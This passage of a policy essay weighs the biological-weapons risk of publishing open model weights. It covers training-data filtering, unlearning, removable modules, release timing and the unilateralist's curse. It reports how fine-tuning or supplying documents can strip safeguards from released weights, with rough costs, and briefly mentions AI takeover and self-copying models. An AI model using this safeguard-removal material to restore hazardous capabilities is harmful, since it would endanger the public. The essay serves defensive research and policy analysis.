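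Nobody knows the true attack rate. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no sign that mid-2025 models helped them complete the central tasks, so the rate for those models might be close to zero. Multiplying a very small risk by a hundred could still leave a small risk. More capable models could raise the rate, and so could a publicised attack that inspired imitators.

The formula counts only harm, but open weights could also help people develop defences. If open tools cut the wait for a defence from 24 months to 12, the expected number of attacks would fall to 0.012, still far more than with the hosted model. But faster vaccine development would also save lives in natural outbreaks, and the formula leaves those lives out.

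A more serious weakness of the example is its assumption that a single defence ends the danger. A vaccine usually protects against one agent or a group of close relatives, while a model that helps with one agent may help with others. Scientists may also be unable to start work on a vaccine until an attack reveals the agent. In that case the vaccine limits the loss from that attack but does not close the window for the next one. If the window stayed open for ten years and the rate of attacks stayed the same, the expected number of attacks would be 0.12, five times the figure for 24 months.

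Defences that work against many agents could shorten the window instead. Ventilation and air filters remove airborne particles, and a well-fitting mask reduces the number a person breathes in. None of these measures depends on identifying the pathogen, so governments can install filters and stockpile masks before any attack. If such measures were effective within three months of a warning, the expected number of attacks in the example would fall from 0.024 to 0.003.

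That is an optimistic assumption, since filters and masks would probably do more to reduce the loss from each attack than to prevent attacks. They do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insect bites. Refitting buildings is expensive, and masks protect people only when they wear them. But clean air would reduce ordinary respiratory infections every winter, so the case for it does not depend on estimates of what AI models might enable. Gronvall makes a similar case for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any future pandemic, natural or deliberate.

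## Safeguards built into the weights

Air filters and DNA screening work whichever model an attacker uses. A developer can also try to make the model itself less useful for weapons work, but with open weights it gets only one attempt, because the safeguard has to be in the files at release. The safeguard also has to keep working after other people modify the files. Fine-tuning can remove refusal training, so developers have looked for more durable safeguards.

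No known safeguard built into a model's weights is permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so developers can realistically aim only to make this too expensive or difficult for most people. A safeguard's value therefore depends on how much computing power, data and skill an attacker would need to restore the capabilities the developer removed.

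The most promising methods act early in training. A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later training mostly changes how the model uses that knowledge, so further training can quickly restore a suppressed ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would stay harmless for longer if it never learned the hazardous material.

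### Filtering out hazardous biology

The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model used all the training data, and the others used filtered versions.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. This check needed little computing power, and more than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous material. A news story about an outbreak might fail the first check and pass the second. The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much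 computing power as training the model, and filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors.

For the main body of data used to train the tested models, the researchers used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, or 8.42 per cent of the total. They tried the classifier only on the data for a short final phase, where it reduced the share removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. The strong results therefore come from a cruder filter that also removed a good deal of harmless science.

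The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. The unfiltered model scored just over 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. That score overstates the model's knowledge, because always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options visible, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still did better than guessing, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

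The team found no overall decline in other abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. It acknowledged, however, that removing so much data could have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats in 10,000 steps. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The filtered models regained some knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not weaken the safeguard, so a filtered model is much less likely to become dangerous by accident when someone adapts it for harmless work.

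### What an attacker would have to spend

Ten thousand steps is a large number in this field, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars in rented computing power. O'Brien and colleagues similarly concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more for very little money.

They put more weight on the difficulty of getting good data. The WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost over 200,000 dollars to make, even though they are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. Someone assembling the dangerous material itself would need expert help and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. This argument is reasonable for a lone attacker but weaker for a capable group that publishes its fine-tuned model for others to use.

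An attacker can also skip fine-tuning and give the model the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents, every defence they tried failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

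In 2025 the team thought this weakness might matter little, since a person who had the documents could read them without a model. O'Brien (2026), one of the study's two lead authors, now thinks that this argument fitted the chatbots of 2025 but overlooked agents, which can give a lot of help even to people who already have the information and skills. O'Brien, a competent programmer, reports still getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. Agents are strongest at programming, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that the benefit in laboratory work was much smaller in 2025. Still, O'Brien's broader warning that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution is hard to dismiss, because O'Brien helped to make the case for filtering.

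### Other filtering experiments

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's own experiment with data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company used a classifier to score each document, then trained one model with the flagged documents and one without. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It did not significantly reduce scores on general knowledge, code or prose.

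This is weaker evidence than O'Brien and colleagues provide. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so there was little to remove, and Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work. The experiment is most useful for showing how filtering can fail. The classifier that did best in a trial on artificial documents prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text. When the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The artificial documents were probably a poor guide to real ones, which the team could discover only by training and testing a model.

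By contrast, OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss appears to have been ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They suspect a filter's effectiveness depends on details of the method, which developers rarely publish.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) looked more closely at what happens as models grow, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Removing only the fragments also keeps the rest of each document in the training data. A classifier has to use the context to do this well, since "virus" might refer to a disease or to malicious software.

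The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After filtering of whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its knowledge of biology fell slightly.

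The factor of 7,000 describes how little knowledge of the subject the model had before anyone tampered with it, not how much fine-tuning it takes to restore that knowledge. Restoring the filtered model's knowledge of medical text took about 13 times as much fine-tuning data as restoring it after unlearning, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Larger filtered models also needed less fine-tuning relative to the computing power used to pretrain them, so an attacker may need proportionally less computing power to restore a larger model, even if the total is higher.

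Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that filtering suppressed the withheld subjects more strongly as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The largest models in both studies were smaller than the 2025 models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and far smaller than Reflection AI's Beam, which has about 501 billion. The trend is encouraging, but neither study tested it in models as large as those that cause most concern. Casper and colleagues add that larger models may learn more from each example, in which case a few documents missed by the filter could matter more.

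### Unlearning and training against tampering

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining, which is expensive to repeat. They can apply unlearning to a finished model, so a developer that recognises a hazard a month before release could still try it.

One method, RMU, trains the model until its internal response to hazardous text resembles random noise, while keeping its response to ordinary text much the same. Another, MaxEnt, makes the model's predictions about hazardous text as uncertain as possible. Circuit breaking is similar, and before any tampering it can match or beat filtering on biology questions.

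These safeguards can fail when someone fine-tunes the model. Rathi and Radford found that a model treated with RMU began to regain its performance on medical text almost immediately. Roland and colleagues reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt with about half a million tokens, a tiny amount for model training. Circuit breaking lost its effect even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Unlearning seems to suppress much of the knowledge without removing it.

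In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates tampering and adjusts the weights so that the tampering works less well. In one version, latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal signals to draw out the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model not to produce it. O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking and found that the combination helped against some hostile prompts but made little difference overall. They left out a more elaborate method, TAR, because other researchers had found that it gave weak protection against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

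The same team also tried teaching models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite documents about biological threats so that the facts were wrong, then mixed these into the training data. The models learned the real facts slightly more slowly during an attack, but their scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The researchers suspect that even false documents familiarised the models with the subject, which made the answers easier to guess.

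A more successful approach suppresses unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered data but regularly interrupted this with weight updates that made them worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to predict well, though this trade-off improved as models grew.

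If the twentyfold increase applied equally to the 50-dollar attack on the 2025 models, the price would rise to about 1,000 dollars, which a funded group could easily afford. Finding 20 times as much suitable text might be a greater obstacle, especially on a subject where little exists. The method also requires the developer to have examples of what it wants to suppress, so it cannot protect against a hazard that nobody has identified.

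### Removable modules

Filtering makes a model less useful to legitimate scientists. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but training two large models is very expensive. Roland and colleagues designed a method called GRAM to produce both versions in one training run.

GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model, which also trains on general text. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete. A company could publish the weights without the virology module and give vetted scientists access to the complete model on its own servers.

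The main test used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, before and after fine-tuning, and left the model's other knowledge largely unchanged. The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens. The attack on the 2025 filtered models used about 600 times as many, so the two results are weak evidence of which safeguard would last longer.

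GRAM was clearly better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. The researchers removed the labels from half the training data, so a filter would let unlabelled virology papers through as ordinary text. The filtered models performed as well on the withheld subjects as a normal model does after 85 per cent of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60 per cent. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from similar papers, even unlabelled ones. This could make up for some of a filter's mistakes, but only in subjects for which the developer had thought to create a module.

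How well the method separates subjects depends on its design. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier method that confined biology knowledge from Wikipedia articles to a removable set of weights. For the same amount of biology removed, it kept more of the model's other knowledge than related methods did. One of those related methods produced a finished model that was only about as good as a weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

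Neither approach helps with a model that has already finished pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this case for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. The method adds new experts, trains them to take over the hazardous knowledge while the original experts forget it, and then deletes the new ones. Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the biology test score in the rest of the model, which a separate cleanup step had to remove. The cleanup edits a model that has already learned the material, and other forms of unlearning have failed in that situation, so its resistance to fine-tuning is very important.

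Some knowledge may be impossible to separate in any of these ways, because the biology behind a vaccine overlaps with the biology behind a weapon. Roland and colleagues did not test how the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, would affect the separation.

### Safeguards for biological design tools

Data filtering is the usual safeguard for biological design tools, though the survey of 375 tools found safeguards of any kind on only 3 per cent. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. That made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for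 other proteins.

In 2025 Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from training, and some of the worrying abilities improved. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without that exclusion, so the experiment could not show how much of the safeguard survived. They therefore trained their own protein models in pairs, one with viral data and one without, and measured how much fine-tuning the second needed to match the first.

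Filtering the training data made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning the models on the removed data then restored the lost ability.

| Size of protein model | Computing needed to restore viral sequence prediction | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million parameters | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
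| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The costs assume a rate of 4 dollars an hour for a data-centre processor, the rate Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest model. Increasing the model's size 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raises the cost roughly 50-fold, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. Most design tools are small, however. Most of the relevant protein sequences are also already public, so the argument that an attacker would struggle to assemble good training data is much weaker here than for language models, where it is fairly strong.

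The initial protection was also uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for over three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's decline in predicting viral sequences, while its ability to predict the effects of mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. An average score can therefore make a filter look more protective against a particular virus than it is. None of these measurements shows how much harm a tool could do, because no accepted test connects them to real danger.

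A tool trained without data on human viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines and antiviral drugs. This affects every honest user, while an attacker can remove the safeguard for less than the price of a laboratory textbook. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the tools or to the most hazardous data instead. Their results give some support to controlling data. When they withheld only some families of virus, the models got worse mainly at those families and did not make up the loss from what they had learned about others. If a laboratory produced a dangerous new dataset and kept it private, existing models probably could not fill the gap. Such controls would not work for sequences that are already public.

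### Hazards nobody thought to filter

All of these methods depend on someone deciding what is hazardous before training ends. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from documents about threats that experts already recognised, and judged success with a test based on the same threats. Even a perfect score on that test would not be evidence about a danger that experts had not yet recognised.

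Better classifiers cannot solve this problem. In a hypothetical example, experts at the time of training recognise 70 per cent of the material that will eventually prove hazardous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of what they recognise. The filter then withholds about two thirds of the hazardous material. Even a filter that caught everything they recognised would withhold only 70 per cent.

Material that the safeguard doesn't exclude goes into the weights along with ordinary science. If researchers discover two years later that a neglected line of work on animal viruses is dangerous, every downloaded copy will already contain that work, even if the safeguard worked as its designers intended.

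A model might gain a dangerous ability from documents that look harmless. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not established which training content leads to which abilities. Models sometimes combine facts from separate harmless texts, so a filter that examines one document at a time could let them all through.

Thinking Machines hypothesizes, more hopefully, that a meaningful share of dangerous biology rests on specific findings, such as the conditions or materials an experiment needs to work. A model would learn these from particular documents and could not easily work them out by reasoning. If so, a developer could withhold them without reducing the model's general intelligence.

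This hypothesis has some merit, because many biological facts, such as how a particular cell will behave in a particular dish, have to be discovered by experiment. The filtering experiments are consistent with it, as is the failure of protein models to make up for missing virus families. But reasoning may still recover part of what a filter removes, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it regained 63 per cent of the performance it had lost in predicting mutations in viral proteins, and 33 per cent on a separate set of experiments. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed better, so the missing data still mattered.

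Language models small enough for these experiments reason poorly, so they are a weak test of the hypothesis. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the 2025 study argued that a capable model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general science if someone described the goal indirectly. In the reader's view, preventing this would require removing so much science or reasoning ability that the model would no longer be much use. This objection has become more serious because current models reason far better than those of 2025.

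If the hypothesis is right that the danger lies in specific documents, anyone who finds those documents can give them to an open-weight model. The better the hypothesis describes biology, the more of its missing capability a filtered model can recover through a search tool or a folder of papers. Withholding documents from training would then protect mainly against people who do not know what to look for. That could include many novices, which would be a worthwhile gain, but an experienced scientist would often know which papers to find.

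A developer can guard against unknown hazards by filtering training data more broadly. Removing nearly all advanced virology would catch many dangers that experts have not yet identified, and Casper and colleagues judge that filtering whole scientific fields has produced more durable results than filtering niche topics. But a hospital in a poor country might want an open-weight model because it can answer questions about infectious disease. A narrow filter would keep the model useful to that hospital but would leave in any hazards the experts had failed to anticipate.

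## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

Tests and filters cannot rule out a hazard that nobody has yet recognised, so a developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights while part of the danger is unknown. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, about clearing forests. A government that waits to clear a forest for farmland can still do so next year, but once it has cleared the forest, it cannot bring back the original if scientists later learn that it held something valuable.

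Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower a project's expected benefit, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict the project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average, then pick the option with the best total, choose irreversible options too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. This happens because the averages leave out the chance to learn something and change course.

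Option value is the gain from keeping the chance to decide later, with more information. (Economists usually call it "quasi-option value", because "option value" has another meaning in environmental economics.) *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) states that the original result applies to an irreversible, all-or-nothing choice when the benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker may learn more about them. The result can hold even when waiting has disadvantages. Economists disagree about how far it extends to choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear, but this matters little for publishing weights, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice.

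### A two-year example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will be useful for two years. It is worth 10 units a year to society with open weights and 6 units a year if the developer hosts it. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hazard that would cause 100 units of harm if the weights were public. If the developer hosts the model, the developer can cut off access in time to prevent any harm.

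| Choice | Value if there is no hazard (90%) | Value if there is a hazard (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the weights now | 20 | −80 | 10 |
| Host for both years | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Host for a year, then open only if no hazard has appeared | 16 | 12 | 15.6 |

The last row assumes that a year of hosting would reveal any hazard. Waiting then gives up 4 in the first year and an average of 0.4 in the second, but it avoids an expected loss of 10. The option value is 3.6, which is how much better waiting is than the better of the two choices that don't depend on what the year reveals.

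Henry's point is easier to see if the model stays useful for five years. Releasing the weights now is then worth 40 and hosting the model throughout is worth 30, so a planner who compared only those two options would release immediately. Waiting one year before deciding is worth more than either, at 44.4.

These results depend heavily on the size of the danger. In the two-year example, if the chance of a hazard were below about 4 per cent, opening now would be best even though waiting a year would reveal everything. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for policy analysts, describes a study of Costa Rican forests that reached a similar conclusion. Option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right.

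A year of hosting may also fail to reveal the hazard. If it reveals one with probability *d*, the developer will sometimes open a hazardous model in the second year and society will bear the full loss. The expected value of waiting becomes

6 + 9.6*d*,

which exceeds the 10 from opening now only when *d* is above about 0.42. If *d* is below 0.625, a year without bad news is so uninformative that the developer would do better to keep hosting the model for the second year too.

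Another developer may publish an equally hazardous model in the meantime. If that happens with probability *q*, waiting prevents less harm. With a year that would reveal any hazard, the value of waiting is

15.6 − 10*q*,

so waiting beats opening now only when *q* is below 0.56. The two problems make each other worse. If the year would reveal only 80 per cent of hazards, *q* has to be below 0.46, and at 60 per cent it has to be below 0.29.

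Much of the argument about open weights can be restated as a disagreement about these numbers. People who accept the same reasoning can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad a hazard would be, how much a delay would reveal, or whether someone else will publish anyway.

### What a year of waiting can reveal

The OECD stresses that delaying a release gains nothing if the delay cannot reduce the uncertainty, and time alone reveals little about a model's biological capabilities. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because it showed in ordinary conversations, but few such conversations would show that a model can troubleshoot virus experiments. SecureBio published its virology test 14 months after the release of the first model to beat the median expert on it, so a one-year delay would have ended before the test was published.

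A year of ordinary hosted use is also a poor guide to what people could do with modified weights. The developer learns most if it spends the year on worst-case testing and gives outside specialists enough access to do the same. Even the most thorough testing will miss some hazards, because they depend on agent software or biological data that nobody has produced yet.

The developer therefore partly controls the chance of learning. A company that hosts its model for a year without funding new tests has a low *d* and little basis for saying it is waiting for evidence. The year could be worthwhile if the company runs a serious testing programme.

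The loss from waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about climate change: governments that wait for better science avoid wasting money but allow more warming in the meantime. If an open-weight model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment a year sooner, the patients who died during that year cannot benefit later. If open weights in the example were worth 14 a year instead of 10, the case for waiting would be considerably weaker, because waiting would be better than opening now only if more than 87 per cent of hazards were found during the year.

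### The lag as a warning period

A developer of open-weight models can also learn from other companies' models. The best open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones, and this lag serves as a warning period because testers may find a dangerous ability while it exists only in models that providers can still restrict.

The lag between proprietary and open-weight models has become shorter. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited by Özcan and colleagues). In 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give a range of 3 to 12 months across abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1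 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, which raises a model's score without making it equally good at new problems, such as those someone planning a biological weapon would face.

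The lag between open-weight and hosted models also differs by subject. In cyberattacks, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matches the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI cautions that its own measurements of the cyber lag do not predict how future open-weight models will compare.

The most recent comparison in biology reports scores rather than a lag in months. *BioStudyBench* (2026) sets AI agents 25 tasks drawn from biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. When the agents had the data and suitable software, the closed models passed 89 per cent of the tasks on average and the open-weight models 70 per cent. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, passed 81.3 per cent, which was below the 94.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but better than the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The tasks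 test medical data analysis, which is only loosely related to the laboratory knowledge that matters most for weapons. The lag in that knowledge could be longer or shorter.

The warning period is useful only if someone finds the hazard before it ends. If the lag is four months and the hazard takes ten months to find, people will already have been able to download a model with the same ability for six months. Defenders also need time to act on a warning. Updating the software that screens DNA orders took ten months, which is longer than most estimates of the lag.

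In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it considered to have unique biological capabilities. Open-weight models would have caught up in October 2026 if they were four months behind in biology, or would catch up in June 2027 if they were twelve months behind.

By the time a developer finishes an open-weight model, other people may have spent months testing hosted models that are at least as capable. If those tests found nothing serious, the developer has less reason to delay release further. But models with similar average scores can differ in their biology capabilities, and testers can miss a hosted model's capabilities when it refuses their requests.

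### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

One reason to judge a release by its marginal risk is that a rival may publish anyway. Kapoor and colleagues point out that marginal risk depends on what the release is compared with. Comparing an open-weight model with web search shows how much AI adds to the danger, while comparing it with a hosted version of the same model isolates the effect of publishing the weights. They also warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since users can get round its safeguards.

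Their method does not automatically favour openness. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and defences are weak. Biology resembles the software case in that much of the information is already public, and the image case in that people are hard to protect once the harm begins.

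Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including one on biological weapons. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increased it.

The method has two acknowledged limits that matter a great deal for an irreversible release. It has no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of publishing or the downsides of not publishing. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has any prior understanding of, so a hazard that researchers discover two years after release could not have been in the comparison that justified the release.

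Each published model also raises the baseline for the comparison. The increase is permanent for open-weight models, whereas a hosted model leaves the baseline when its provider switches it off.

Capability can rise a lot over several releases even when the increase from each one looks small. On text-only virology questions, scores rose from 27.3 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, to 52 per cent for Beam in November 2026, though the sets of questions differed slightly. Between those dates, Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to add only a little to existing open models. Reflection AI later made a similar judgment about Beam, and both were probably right. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target".

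A developer could instead compare each model with what people could download on a fixed date. Suppose every release raises the risk by 5 per cent, and developers agree to stop when the total is 25 per cent above the starting point. The fifth release would break the limit. Using a fixed date would reveal the cumulative increase, but only the fifth developer would have to hold back, even though its model adds no more risk than the others did. Tse and colleagues propose a milder version, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

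### When an equivalent is already available

The fifth developer could reply that refusing to publish would prevent very little. If people can already download four models that give nearly the same help, a dangerous user will use one of those, and withholding the fifth will hurt only honest users. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning when a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. In the two-year example, this corresponds to a *q* of 1, which reduces the value of waiting to 5.6, well below the 10 from opening now.

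The reply is strong for a model that trails the best open weights but weak for one that leads them. Its strength also depends on what "equivalent" means, because two models may get the same test score even though one runs on a home computer and the other needs a rack of data-centre processors. Publishing the smaller one gives the ability to many more people. An additional hazardous model also makes a partial recall harder, because sites and hosting companies have another family of files to trace and remove.

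"Someone has published it" is also a much better argument than "someone will", because a developer can check whether it is true. Developers who act on a forecast that someone will publish can make it come true. Two companies might each prefer that neither publishes, but both will publish if each expects the other to. Although *q* is fixed in the example, in practice a company that publishes a leading model puts pressure on its rivals to follow, and a company that holds back may make it easier for others to do the same.

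### Greenblatt's estimate

In mid-2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to put realistic numbers on both sides of the decision. Greenblatt compared a world with open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons to one where such models existed only as hosted services with good safeguards.

Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights would cause an average of about 100,000 more deaths a year, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Most years would have none of these deaths, because the average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which Greenblatt takes to have killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt assumes that open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. If every pandemic were that size, an increase of 0.1 points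 would mean an average of 30,000 more deaths a year, and 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points.

Greenblatt valued each life at 1 million to 10 million dollars and put the damage at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with hosting the same models. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits are that large.

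The number of people who would attempt an attack is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Terrorists could already use simpler means than biology to do more damage than they do, which suggests that very few are trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agrees that there are few potential attackers but worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do.

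The estimate also applies only to models that give amateurs real help. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that OpenAI's o3 could do so if used as effectively as possible. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later found no sign that models of that generation helped beginners complete the central tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Greenblatt's assumption is therefore more plausible for current models than for those available when the estimate appeared.

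Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the risk of advanced AI systems taking control from humans, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30 per cent. Open weights could do this by supporting safety research outside the big companies. They could also show the public and governments what AI can do, which might help to prevent other disasters too, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

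The conclusion depends on a very small effect. There are about 8.2 billion people, so 100,000 deaths a year equals, in expected deaths, a 1-in-82,000 chance each year of everyone dying. If a year of open releases lowered the risk of human extinction by more than that, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. Nobody can measure a change that small. An equally small effect in the opposite direction would reverse the conclusion, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights might also help outsiders make AI more powerful.

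The largest open models may also do little to support safety research. A critic found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's full-size models, and noted that they mostly used much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models instead and get most of the research benefit with less biological risk. Greenblatt expects researchers to use larger models as the tools improve, but sees a substantial chance that further open releases will hardly affect safety research.

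Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, because the deaths are a large harm and the benefit is uncertain. Developers who go ahead should at least filter virology out of the training data, test their models properly and support better screening of DNA orders. Greenblatt would view open weights less favourably if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their hosted models, because publishing weights would then help those researchers less. Greenblatt would probably oppose open weights altogether once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

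In terms of the two-year example, Greenblatt accepts a large hazard and adds a benefit that most assessments leave out. Waiting still has option value, because a developer persuaded by the argument could host a model for a year to learn whether the biological risk is real, though the safety research would start a year later.

### The unilateralist's curse

Greenblatt also thinks a single company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without the approval of an impartial and legitimate body. No such body currently makes these decisions, so each developer decides for itself, and any one of them can make a capability permanently public.

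This creates a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, even if every developer is careful and well-meaning. Suppose ten companies have similar models, publishing any of them would be a mistake, and each company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 20 companies it is about 88 per cent. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is wrong.

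The curse makes it harder for any one developer to justify waiting. In the two-year example, waiting loses its advantage once the chance that a rival publishes reaches 56 per cent. With nine rivals acting independently, the chance is that high if each has about a 9 per cent probability of publishing. A cautious company may then correctly calculate that its restraint achieves little, even though most of its rivals are cautious too.

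Commercial pressure makes a harmful release more likely, because the company receives much of the benefit and other people bear most of the harm. Some companies may test less thoroughly than others. Özcan and colleagues observe that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's.

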